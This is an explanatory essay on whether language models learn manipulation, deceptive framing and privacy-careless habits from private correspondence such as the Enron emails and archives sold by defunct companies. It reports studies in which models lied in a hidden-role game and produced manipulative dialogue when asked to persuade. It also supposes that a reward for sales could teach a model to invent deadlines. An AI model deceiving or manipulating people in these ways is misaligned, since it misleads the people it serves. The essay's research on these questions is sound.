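# What Language Models Learn About Persuasion and Manipulation from Private Correspondence

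## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing an enormous amount of human text. Much of it comes from public sources such as websites, books and code. Developers also train on private correspondence, meaning text that people write for particular recipients and not for publication, such as email, direct messages, workplace chat and customer-service logs. In November 2026 a US bankruptcy judge let Google buy roughly 100 million emails and half a billion chat messages from the defunct Spirit Airlines, which Google intends to use for AI training, as Smalley reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026). In private correspondence, people pressure one another, sometimes unfairly, and write things about each other that they would never post. The question is whether models learn manipulation, misleading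 presentation or careless handling of personal information from such text at a higher rate than from public text.

### One sales email, a million times

Suppose a software salesperson emails a customer that a 20% discount ends at midnight on Friday. The deadline is made up. On Monday the discount is still on offer, and another customer gets the same email with the deadline moved to a later Friday. The trick is common enough that Canada's Competition Bureau warns shoppers about it in *The urgency is fake, but the deception is real* (2024), which names email among the places where sellers use it. In the UK, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a limited time in order to force a quick decision.

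Suppose a developer trains a model on a million emails like that one. The model might learn that a discount goes with a deadline, and it might also retain the customer's name. It can't learn from the email alone that the deadline was a lie, because an email with a false deadline can match one with a true deadline word for word. So the model may learn that sales emails have deadlines and add one when nobody has mentioned any. The invented deadline would mislead a customer even if the model had no intent to deceive.

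(A company's archive might hold more than the email, though. If the salesperson also messaged a colleague that the discount has no end date, the archive contains both the lie and the knowledge behind it. Public text probably offers that pairing less often. Whether it makes a difference to what a model learns is something only an experiment could settle.)

### How training works, and where private text can enter

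The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model processes a huge corpus and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in a similar style. For example, it can write the second half of a sales email when given the first.

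The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for the model to imitate. A company that wants a support chatbot could fine-tune a model on its own support logs, and the model would then copy its human agents' good and bad writing habits.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from human ratings or an automatic check. Private text can supply the starting situation, such as a real customer's complaint that the model must answer, or a record of which replies people preferred, but what the model learns from it depends on the reward. If the reward is a closed sale, the model could learn to invent a deadline by trial and error, without having read an email that used this tactic. A model's use of the tactic therefore doesn't by itself show that it learned it from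 private emails.

Developers disclose some information about the private data they use in training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists private datasets from third parties, chats from users who allow this use or send feedback, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. A separate Anthropic notice mentions non-public datasets obtained from businesses. The EU's template for such summaries includes these categories, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the template defines a "private" dataset as one that is not publicly available, so it could be either a licensed archive of textbooks or somebody's mailbox. Anthropic describes its unlicensed private datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types", and does not break them down by training stage.

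The stage of training at which a model sees correspondence matters a great deal. A million sales emails of 200 tokens each come to 200 million tokens. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's training corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so the emails would make up at most 0.002% of it. In fine-tuning, the same emails could be all of the training data.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deceptive framing

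Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does. For example, a salesperson might tell a customer in an email that a piece of software halves the time spent on invoices, and attach the measurements. There is nothing wrong with this, because the customer can check the numbers and say no.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, and it doesn't require a falsehood. For example, a salesperson might use guilt by telling a customer that she will lose her job unless he buys the software, which gives him no reason to want it. The UK Act also bans salespeople from saying this, even when the job really is at risk.

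Philosophers have not agreed on a sharper definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) tests theories against ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on yours). Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers gaslighting but has trouble with guilt trips, since the target usually knows what is going on. If manipulation is trickery, the invented deadline counts but nagging doesn't. Pressure short of coercion does include nagging, but most philosophers who write about pressure hold only that some manipulation takes this form. The phrase "bypassing or exploiting" is deliberately loose so that it covers both trickery and pressure.

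Some definitions also require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason. This requirement is hard to apply to a language model, whose intentions are disputed, and not much easier to apply to an old email whose author nobody can question. It's more practical to judge the text by the methods it uses.

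Readers disagree about what counts as manipulation. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) paid seven people to label simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labelers reached 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative at all, but only 0.23 on whether it contained guilt-tripping. A count of guilt trips in a mailbox is therefore likely to depend a good deal on who labels the messages.

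Deceptive framing means presenting facts so that the reader forms a false belief, with or without a false statement. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, gives the example of a trader who launches a product at £120 in April, drops the price to £90 in May, keeps it there, and is still advertising a reduction in July. The product did once cost £120, but the buyer believes £90 is a bargain, below the usual price, when it is the usual price. In advice on an earlier set of consumer rules, the CMA said more generally that information can deceive even when it is literally true.

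Presentation can be slanted without being deceptive in this sense. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to ask whether a surgeon who exploits the effect is manipulating the patient. The surgeon may be, but the patient believes nothing false. The invented deadline, by contrast, gives the customer a false belief and rushes them into acting before they can check it.

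### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when asked, while its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A model that writes a convincing sales email with a fake deadline at a user's request demonstrates a capability. If the user asks only for a polite follow-up to a customer and the model makes up a deadline, that is evidence of a propensity.

Models with similar capabilities can have different tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured tendencies such as risk aversion and found that these differences led systems with similar abilities to perform differently, in predictable ways. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that unsafe tendencies can emerge without being explicitly taught, for example when a model picks up higher-level concepts from training data and applies them elsewhere. With private correspondence,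 a change in tendencies is a more interesting worry than a gain in capability, because a model that can already write a fake deadline on request would learn little new skill from a million more examples, but its tendencies could still shift.

Contro and colleagues give a feel for the size of the gap. They had three models from 2024 generate conversations under different instructions. When the prompt demanded a specific manipulative tactic, labelers saw manipulation in about 84% of conversations. When it asked the chatbot only to be helpful, the figure was 10%. The surprise lies in between: told merely to be persuasive, the models produced conversations that labelers called manipulative 75% of the time. (Each model was writing both halves of an imaginary dialogue, so these are closer to scripts than to behavior toward a real person.)

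So "unasked" comes in degrees, since a model given a goal to push is in a different position from one that is just answering a question. In experiments with human participants, Akbulut and colleagues gave some versions of the model a hidden goal and orders to use particular manipulative cues, and gave others the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. They found that how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A model could therefore become more manipulative without becoming more effective, and a test that measured only changed minds would miss the increase in manipulation.

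### Retaining a message and learning a tactic from it

Memorization is the retention of particular training text. It is evident when a model reproduces the text or assigns it an unusually high probability compared with similar text that was not in its training data. Learning a tactic is a kind of generalization, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes as using underlying patterns in the training data to generate new outputs.

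Memorization and generalization can produce the same output. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on the question of what 2 to the power of 100 is, together with the 31-digit answer. If the model later gives that answer, it may have stored the digits or done the multiplication. Similarly, a model that writes "offer ends Friday" has not necessarily memorized anyone's email. If it adds the customer's name, the account number and a typo from the original email, it almost certainly has. If it invents a deadline for a product that didn't exist when training ended, it is applying a tactic it learned.

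The difference between memorization and generalization matters for remedies. Removing names and account numbers from an archive makes it harder for a model to leak them, but leaves every false deadline in the text. The two processes are also not fully independent. *Learned or Memorized?* cites research suggesting that some memorization may be necessary for generalizing well.

### Contextual privacy

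Personal information is rarely just secret or not secret. Contextual privacy means sharing it only where the norms of the situation in which someone gave it allow. (The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the idea under the name "contextual integrity".)

A flight attendant might email her supervisor that she starts chemotherapy on Monday. The supervisor forwards the email to the person who arranges medical leave, which is an appropriate flow and the reason she wrote. Later, an AI system with access to the mailbox drafts a reply to a colleague who wants to swap shifts, and mentions the chemotherapy. The information is still true, but the reply would tell someone she didn't choose to tell. A system that refused to pass the information to the leave office would also get privacy wrong, because it would withhold something she wanted passed on.

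The terms of the Spirit Airlines sale partly follow this logic. Smalley reports that after the flight attendants' union objected, Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug-test results and disciplinary records, and to have the rest de-identified. However, excluding certain types of records can leave sensitive information in the others, because a chat about swapping shifts can contain the same fact as a medical file.

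Correspondence can also contain improper flows of information. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) documented US campaigns and political groups disclosing people's email addresses to one another, against privacy policies and the recipients' expectations. A model trained on such correspondence might leak what it memorized, or it might learn careless norms for sharing information and apply them to what users later confide. Tests for leaked training data won't necessarily detect those norms.

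### Four questions and a comparison

With these terms the large question breaks into four smaller ones, each of which somebody could test.

1. Is manipulation more common in private text? This is about base rates, the share of messages that contain a given behavior, and answering it takes careful counting and no model at all.
2. Does a model learn manipulation from private text, and not from the public text it also trained on? Advertisements, novels and advice columns are full of guilt trips, so the presence of a tactic in somebody's email doesn't make the email its source.
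3. Does the model then use the tactic unasked? A test has to give it an ordinary job and see what it does.
4. Does private text change how the model treats personal information, both the details it memorized and the details that users give it later?

All four need a matched public comparison if the answer is to be "higher than from public text". For base rates, that means setting sales emails beside public sales pages for similar products. Set them beside an encyclopedia and the result will mostly reveal that salespeople sell things. For training, it means taking two copies of one model, giving them equal amounts of text on the same subjects, and varying only whether the text was private. Write *m* for the share of ordinary tasks in which a model manipulates. The quantity of interest is then

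*m*(after private text) − *m*(after matched public text).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model manipulates in 2% of tasks before training on sales emails and in 8% after. If its twin also reaches 8% after training on public advertisements, the difference between the two trained models is zero, and the increase is due to the sales content rather than to the emails being private.

Good matches between private and public text are hard to make, partly because mailboxes are hard to get. Private text also differs from public text in that it addresses one known person, who may reply and who shares a history with the writer. Those features may be what makes manipulation possible. Matching too strictly would remove them, but if the matching is too loose, the researcher will be comparing texts as different as sales emails and encyclopedias.

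Most studies make no such comparison. The political-email study covers more than 300,000 messages but has no matched set of the same campaigns' public posts. Researchers who want examples of manipulation between individuals often don't use private messages. Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, for example, examines MentalManip, a dataset of 4,000 fictional dialogues from film scripts. There appears to be no published experiment that trains otherwise identical models on matched private and public text and compares how much they manipulate.

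## What private correspondence reaches training, and how much manipulation it contains

The best-documented private correspondence in a training corpus comes from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. While investigating the company, the federal energy regulator published the mailboxes of about 150 employees, many of them senior managers. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) included the emails in *The Pile*, an open collection of 22 text sources for pretraining language models. They wanted models to learn how people write email, and their other sources contained hardly any.

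The emails take up 0.88 of the Pile's 825 gibibytes. Gao and colleagues gave them double weight, as they did many of their other sources, which brings the emails to 0.14% of the training mix. Film and television subtitles make up 1.55%. A model trained on this mix therefore meets about eleven times as much subtitle text as Enron email, and a good deal of screen dialogue consists of people lying to each other. (Whether 0.14% of a corpus can change a model's habits is a question for pretraining experiments.)

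The Enron emails are also an unusual example of private text because anyone can download them, while most of the correspondence that developers now buy has never been public.

### The market for a closed company's messages

SimpleClosure, a US firm that handles the paperwork of shutting down startups, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub in April 2026. Its clients can sell their code, email and workplace chats from Slack there. SimpleClosure says AI labs are "among the most active buyers". In the year before the launch, it brokered nearly 100 such deals, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which relays reporting by Forbes. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected it to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review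 Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article.

Futurism's *Whale Fall* puts the proceeds of those first deals at over $1 million, which could mean an average of little more than $10,000 per deal. But one SimpleClosure client, the transcription company cielo24, received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets, according to the Forbes extract in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Either the total was well over $1 million or most sellers got very little. A founder who closed a crypto startup in 2026 got about $25,000 for the code and expected roughly $15,000 more for the workspace data.

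The Spirit Airlines archive is far larger, with 600 million emails and chat messages. Hong (2026) reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that Google's winning bid was $10 million, against $7.5 million from the AI data company Mercor. Google's bid comes to less than two cents per message, even if none of it was for the spreadsheets, calendars and software code in the same sale.

Buyers also approach companies that aren't bankrupt. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced that HubSpot was acquiring it, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for its Slack chats, files, meeting transcripts and other internal data. Warmly's chief executive turned down that offer and several similar ones, according to the Chinese business daily 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). The same article reports that Protege, another data company, has handled deals worth at least $100 million so far in 2026, up from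 about $30 million in the same period of 2025. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its model Grok, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026).

Protege's chief executive says, partly as a sales pitch, that AI labs have more or less scraped the whole internet and now need real interactions between people. No company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, so nobody outside the labs can say how much such data improves a model.

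These reports also describe the messages only in general terms. Nick Heiner, who leads development of practice environments at the data company Surge AI, cares more about varied and detailed conversations than about volume, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*. A firm with rich Slack discussions may therefore get a better price than one that also sells its email and calendars. A buyer with those preferences might end up with many arguments between colleagues and few sales emails, or the reverse.

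### Text to copy and offices to practice in

Developers can use an archive in two ways, and most reporting on these sales concerns only one. Surge AI buys data to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces where an AI agent practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. One task is planning a coworker's birthday celebration. Another company, micro1, sells labs a mock holding company called Roots, where agents practice financial work and managing calendars. Gizmodo also cites an earlier report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such gyms.

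科创板日报 gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website and files a ticket. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, somebody emails the solution, and the code archive records a related change. If a developer trains a model to imitate this text, the model learns to predict what each person wrote next, including an engineer's sarcastic remark about the employee. In a gym, the model might see only the ticket and the state of the software, and earn its reward when the login works. It could still come across the sarcastic remark in a Slack channel, but it would not be directly trained to reproduce it.

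So a training environment built from manipulative emails doesn't necessarily teach a model to manipulate by example. A poorly designed reward could still teach it to, and the model could practice on simulated customers with realistic worries drawn from the archive.

Nothing prevents a buyer from using one archive in both ways. Google says only that the Spirit data can help improve its "products and AI models". A sale therefore shows that private text has reached a developer, or soon will, but not whether any model learned to write like the people in it.

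### What de-identification removes

SimpleClosure says it removes all personally identifiable information before a sale. In April its chief executive was still holding back parts of Asset Hub because removing that information was difficult and the company wanted the process to be "rock solid". Google told Fortune that it "will not receive any personal information" from the Spirit data.

The flight attendants' union disputed that in August. Its court filing argued that the sale's privacy protections covered customers, while most of the sensitive material concerned employees. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, list what the original agreement included: employee data going back to 1986, payroll records, tax forms, and messages that might reveal a health condition or an attempt to organize against management. (Both work at EPIC,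 a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the union.)

According to Constantin's *Spirit Airlines data* (2026), the agreement also required the cleaned data to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that links between records must survive. If the process replaces a flight attendant's name with "Employee 4071", it has to do so in every email, chat and timesheet. Without those links, nobody could follow the login problem from the ticket to the fix, and the archive would be much less useful for training agents. But the links also connect the details about each person. If the records show that Employee 4071 works out of Fort Lauderdale, has twins and swapped shifts every Tuesday in March, anyone who knew her can soon identify her. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji warn of this kind of re-identification, in which someone combines supposedly anonymous records with emails and other documents about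 the same person.

Under the original terms, Google chose the firm to do the cleaning, paid for it, and could comment on its work. The stricter terms the judge approved in November add a mandatory review by an independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, and Google has promised not to re-identify anyone, Smalley reported. A court-appointed ombudsman had separately credited both companies with "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. Whether the cleaning works on half a billion chat messages will depend on its error rate, and neither side has published one.

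Consistent pseudonyms would also let a model track manipulation over months, including who pressured whom and who gave in, which a public sales page doesn't show.

### Chatbot conversations and recorded calls

People also write privately to chatbots, and developers reuse some of those conversations. Some services train on them only with permission, while others do so unless the user opts out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Google said in the summer of 2026 that it would train on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out. Meta's privacy policy lets it use conversations with its assistant to personalize content and advertisements, which is separate from training. Some services offer temporary chats that they don't use for training.

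Several lawsuits allege that companies took more data than people had agreed to give. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of training on sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Ruehr notes in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* that other plaintiffs allege Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, trained its tool on users' conversations.

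*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three more cases. In one, a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She alleges that SoundHound transcribed the call, took her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI models. Her evidence includes SoundHound's privacy policy, which says the company uses conversational data to improve its services, so the argument is largely about notice and consent. In another, a plaintiff alleges that the notetaker Granola uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans. The customer can opt out, but other people in the meeting can't if they don't have an account.

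The third case, against Google, is weaker evidence about training because a model can summarize an inbox without training on it. The plaintiffs allege that Google switched on Gemini features that could access and analyze private messages in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had neither identified any personal information that Gemini accessed nor shown concrete harm. They have since amended the complaint.

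Even when developers train on chatbot conversations, these are an unusual source of examples of manipulation. A model wrote one side of each conversation. The user's messages may well include flattery or threats meant to get around a refusal, but developers who fine-tune on chats usually train the model to imitate only the assistant's replies.

### Lies that people admit to

Private correspondence does reach training, and the supply is growing. It is harder to establish how much manipulation it contains, because that requires knowing what each writer believed and intended. A few researchers have solved part of this problem by asking the writers, but their studies count lies, so they miss guilt trips that rely on true statements.

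Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie (2004), in *Deception and Design*, had 28 students record their social interactions, and the lies they told in them, for a week. The students lied in 14% of email exchanges, 21% of instant-messaging conversations, 27% of face-to-face conversations and 37% of phone calls. Hancock and colleagues argue that people lie less by email because it leaves a record and gives them time to think, while an awkward question on the phone needs an answer at once. Markowitz (2022) repeated the study with 250 people in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Deception and Design* and again found less lying by email than by phone, though the differences between media were small.

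If that explanation is right, it is mildly reassuring about training data. A message can end up in an archive only because it left a record, and the record is part of what discourages people from lying in it. Meeting notetakers and voice agents weaken the reassurance, since they turn the most lie-prone kinds of conversation into text. (People who know about the transcript may start to behave as they do in email, of course.)

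An email exchange can contain many messages, so the share of messages with a lie in them is probably lower than 14%. For *Deception in Mobile Dating Conversations*, Markowitz and Hancock (2018) measured that share on dating apps by having people rate the messages they had sent to a match before meeting in person. About 7% were deceptive. Most of those lies served to make the writer look better or to manage when the two would meet or talk, such as "My phone died", and few look like attempts to exploit anyone.

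The best message-by-message labels come from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. No player is strong enough to win alone, so they spend most of the game negotiating in private, making alliances that they eventually break. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded 17,289 messages from 12 online games. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and recipients marked whether it seemed truthful.

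Senders marked only about 5% of the messages as lies. That is low for a game in which betrayal is a large part of the appeal, and it suggests that counting lies understates manipulation. A player who plans to attack an ally on Friday may spend the week sending accurate, friendly messages so that the ally will believe one false promise, and only that promise counts as a lie. Recipients missed most of the lies, so reading through a mailbox for suspicious messages is probably an unreliable way to find manipulation.

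Diplomacy players also know that the others may deceive them and have agreed to play anyway. Their 5% can't stand in for the rate in a company's email, where a false promise may cost somebody a pension. (Developers have trained on private Diplomacy messages all the same, most famously for Meta's game-playing system Cicero.)

### Why nobody can count the lies in Enron's email

The Enron emails are real correspondence from a company whose executives ran a famous fraud, but no labels show which messages are deceptive. Suppose a manager told a colleague that a division was in good financial shape when it was losing money. The message is a lie if the manager knew about the losses, a mistake if the manager didn't, and possibly a joke if both knew. Trial records show what some people knew about some events, but they don't cover the hundreds of thousands of emails about subjects such as lunch, gas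 prices and fantasy football.

In *Detecting Unusual and Deceptive Communication in Email*, Keila and Skillicorn (2005) ranked the Enron emails by how well each fitted a profile of deceptive wording. The profile came from earlier psychological research, which had linked lying to markers such as fewer first-person pronouns and more negative-emotion words. The method can pick out emails that deserve a closer look, but it can't measure the rate of deception, because nobody knows how many of the high-ranking emails are deceptive or how many lies rank low because they don't fit the profile.

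Researchers could instead ask outsiders to label what looks manipulative. This avoids having to know the writer's intent, but the labelers have to agree with each other, and those who labeled Contro and colleagues' simulated conversations hardly agreed on guilt-tripping. With real email, they would also lack the correspondents' shared history, which they may need to tell whether "I'm sure you'll do the right thing" is encouragement or a threat.

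### What film scripts can and can't stand in for

Many studies of manipulative language rely on MentalManip, a dataset of 4,000 dialogues that avoids the problem of access by using film scripts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it by searching a collection of movie dialogues for passages likely to contain manipulation. People then labeled about 70% of the selected dialogues as manipulative. Because the search favored manipulative passages, that figure doesn't measure how often people, or even film characters, manipulate each other.

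Manipulation is also easier to see in the dialogues than in private messages. A screenwriter has two minutes to make an audience notice that a husband is gaslighting his wife, while a real husband can do it over years and has every reason to hide it. A detector that does well on MentalManip may therefore miss much of the manipulation in real correspondence. And since scripts are public text, the dataset is, if anything, evidence that models can get plenty of examples of manipulation without access to private messages.

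### Selling and campaigning, in private and in public

One would expect private text to be most manipulative in sales, but there appears to be no published count of manipulation in one-to-one sales emails or in the scripts that customer-service agents use to talk people out of canceling. Researchers have collected donated chat messages, but mostly to study features such as spelling and emoji. The dating study is a rare case in which people handed over real messages and labeled the deception in them.

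The closest estimate of how often promotional email is manipulative comes from *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, which covers the 2020 US election cycle. The study measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive the recipient directly, for example by making a mass email look like a reply in an existing conversation, and the median active sender used such tactics in 5% of emails. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or apply pressure, and the median active sender used these in 37% of emails.

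Those numbers are high, but a fundraising email to a million people is barely private correspondence and is closer to an advertisement. The sender has never met the recipients, and anyone can sign up to receive such emails, which is how the researchers collected them.

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used an automated search to check about 11,000 shopping websites for designs that push customers into decisions, such as countdown timers and claims that stock is running low. They found at least one on about 11% of the sites, and outright deception on 183 sites, or under 2%. The 11% is a minimum, because the search missed designs it couldn't recognize. It also can't be compared directly with the 37% for political email, because that figure is a share of a typical sender's emails, not of websites, and the two studies looked for different tactics.

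Deception rates on forums and review sites are no easier to compare. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, estimated that a low single-digit percentage of hotel reviews were fake, which is near the rates for Diplomacy and dating messages. The similarity could be a coincidence, because they used a text classifier and corrected for its errors, whereas the Diplomacy players reported their own lies.

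One experiment kept the kind of text the same and varied who could see it. Guillory and Hancock (2012), in *The Effect of LinkedIn on Deception in Resumes*, had 119 people write a traditional offline resume, a private LinkedIn profile or a public one. The amount of deception was about the same overall, but people writing LinkedIn resumes lied less about their work experience and responsibilities, which former colleagues could check, and more about their interests and hobbies, which they couldn't.

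A resume isn't correspondence, and 119 people is a small sample, but this study comes much closer to the comparison needed here than any of the email studies. It suggests a different hypothesis, that privacy may have more effect on which falsehoods people risk than on how many they tell. A seller, for example, might falsely tell a customer by email that no one else has been offered a discount, because other customers can't see the email and object.

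### Whether private text is more manipulative

Existing studies do not show that private correspondence in general contains more manipulation than public writing. Studies of personal email and chat report rates of lying, but no matched rate for public writing. There is good evidence that political emails frequently pressure their readers, but no matching count for the same campaigns' public posts. There are no usable rates of manipulation for workplace chat, individual sales emails or retention scripts, which make up much of what developers are now buying or collecting.

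The missing count of manipulation in private correspondence would not be especially hard to make. Companies that buy the archives of startups that have shut down already have most of the material. A startup's sales emails and its old website advertise the same product to the same customers, so labelers could compare them without being told which text was private. The startup's Slack archive might also show which sales deadlines were real.

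## What a model should absorb from mixed sources, and what pretraining experiments show

A model trained on both private correspondence and public text learns from the whole mixture, so the effect of one source depends on how large it is and how closely a given prompt resembles it. Even if somebody made that count and found manipulation ten times as often in private correspondence as in public text, the model wouldn't become ten times as manipulative.

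### The arithmetic of a mixed corpus

In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty over a corpus is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 3% of the texts that open in a certain way go on to announce a deadline, the best prediction after that opening is a 3% chance of a deadline, whether or not the deadlines are honest.

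Now let the corpus have several sources. Call the text so far *x*, a manipulative tactic *y*, and a source *s*. The rules of probability give

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

For each source, the equation multiplies the chance that *x* comes from that source by how often the tactic follows *x* there, then adds up the results. The equation holds for the frequencies in the corpus, so a model that matched those frequencies perfectly would satisfy it even if nobody labeled the sources.

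Here is an example with invented figures. Private text is 0.1% of the training tokens and is manipulative 5% of the time. Public text is the other 99.9% and is manipulative 0.5% of the time. Averaged over all contexts, the rate is

0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.5% = 0.5045%.

Without the private text, the overall rate of manipulative text would be 0.5%. The private text is ten times as manipulative, but including it raises the overall rate by less than a hundredth of its value. Public text still contains about 100 times as much manipulative material. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, roughly 50 billion manipulative tokens would come from public sources and 500 million from private ones.

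The picture changes when the prompt gives the source away. Take a draft that begins "Hi Dana, great talking on Tuesday. Before I send the contract over". If that opening looks 60% likely to come from private email, the rate becomes

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 3.2%,

more than six times the average. (To get from a 0.1% share to 60%, the opening has to be about 1,500 times as common in private text as in public text. That sounds like a lot, but a first name, a shared phone call and an unsent contract might manage it between them.)

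A model should learn most of its ability to manipulate from public text, because there is so much more of it. Private text should matter most in contexts that resemble it, such as drafting a follow-up inside a salesperson's mailbox, and should make almost no difference to unrelated requests, such as one for a pancake recipe. A test made up of ordinary chatbot questions could therefore miss the effect of private text entirely.

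The 3.2% alone doesn't show how much training on private text changed the model. A model trained without any would continue Dana's email based on the public text most like it, such as published email templates, leaked messages and novels. If that public text is manipulative 0.5% of the time, adding private text raises the rate from 0.5% to 3.2%, an increase of 2.7 percentage points. If it is manipulative 4% of the time, the rate rises from 4% to 4.6%, an increase of 0.6 points. Distinguishing between these cases requires a matched public comparison.

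The formula describes a perfect predictor, so it gives only a starting estimate that experiments can overturn. A real model uses the same weights in every context, so a pattern learned from one source can affect its predictions for others. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, also deliberately moves the assistants people use away from the frequencies in the corpus.

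### Did Enron's emails teach models to lie?

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had language models play a hidden-role game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model was secretly the Fascist leader and won if the other players elected it president. They demanded to know which side it was on. Lying was against the rules, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

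In an appendix, DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up deceptive strategies from Enron's emails, which are part of the Pile. They call the emails' inclusion a "direct pathway" but offer no experiment to support this.

The proportions count against the idea. The emails make up about 0.14% of the Pile's training mix. Even if every email were deceptive and only 0.5% of the other text were, the other text would still contain more than three times as much deceptive material as the emails.

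The game is also a poor match for the emails. Its prompt is a rulebook followed by a transcript of speeches and votes, which looks much more like a log from an online game forum than an energy trader's inbox. According to the formula, a model continuing that transcript should hardly draw on the Enron emails. The prompt's instruction to play ruthlessly to win is also a simpler explanation.

The Enron explanation is a small part of the study, and DeLeeuw and colleagues don't rely on it. They acknowledge that they can't confirm it across models, since most companies don't publish what they train on. They conclude that models lie because winning is rewarded and oversight is weak. Testing the Enron explanation would require training a model without the emails and checking whether it lies less.

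### Taking the emails out

A similar model existed two years earlier. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on different selections of text. They trained nine of these on the Pile, leaving out one group of sources at a time. The "Social" group, which made up 1.2% of the data, contained the Enron emails, along with subtitles, chat logs, European Parliament proceedings and posts from the tech site Hacker News.

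The experiments measured how often a model produced toxic text, meaning text that an automatic classifier judged profane, insulting, explicit or threatening, and how well it could recognize such text after fine-tuning. They didn't measure lying or manipulation. Removing the Social group raised the toxic-output score by only 0.4% and the recognition score by only 0.1%. Removing books cut toxic output by 6.2%, and removing a collection of web pages popular on Reddit cut it by 5.2%. The books and the web pages each made up about 7% of the data, and both had high concentrations of toxic text.

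This is roughly consistent with small sources having small effects. But it is weak evidence about manipulation, because a message can state a false deadline politely. The Enron emails were also a very small part of the Social group, so the subtitles could have canceled any effect they had. The detailed results hint at such canceling. Without the Social group, the share of already toxic prompts that drew a toxic continuation fell from 88.9% to 85.4%, while the share for harmless prompts rose from 45.4% to 47.2%.

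Other results from the same study don't fit the arithmetic well. Removing Wikipedia, which was only 2.1% of the data, raised toxic output by 4.2%. Removing Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web that made up 26.9% of the data, lowered toxic output by only 2.1%. In a separate set of models trained on web pages, removing the lowest-quality pages made the models more toxic, and so did removing the highest-quality ones. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this may be chance. But the results suggest that the size and character of a model's sources aren't enough to predict its behavior.

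### Why a rare source might still matter

A defender of the Enron claim could answer that a source's share of the corpus is the wrong measure, because some tactics may hardly appear in public text. "After everything I did for you in March" works only on someone who remembers what happened in March, and the readers of a web page don't. If a tactic appears only in private text, the model can learn it only from that 0.1% of the corpus, but 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is still 10 billion tokens, which is plenty to learn from.

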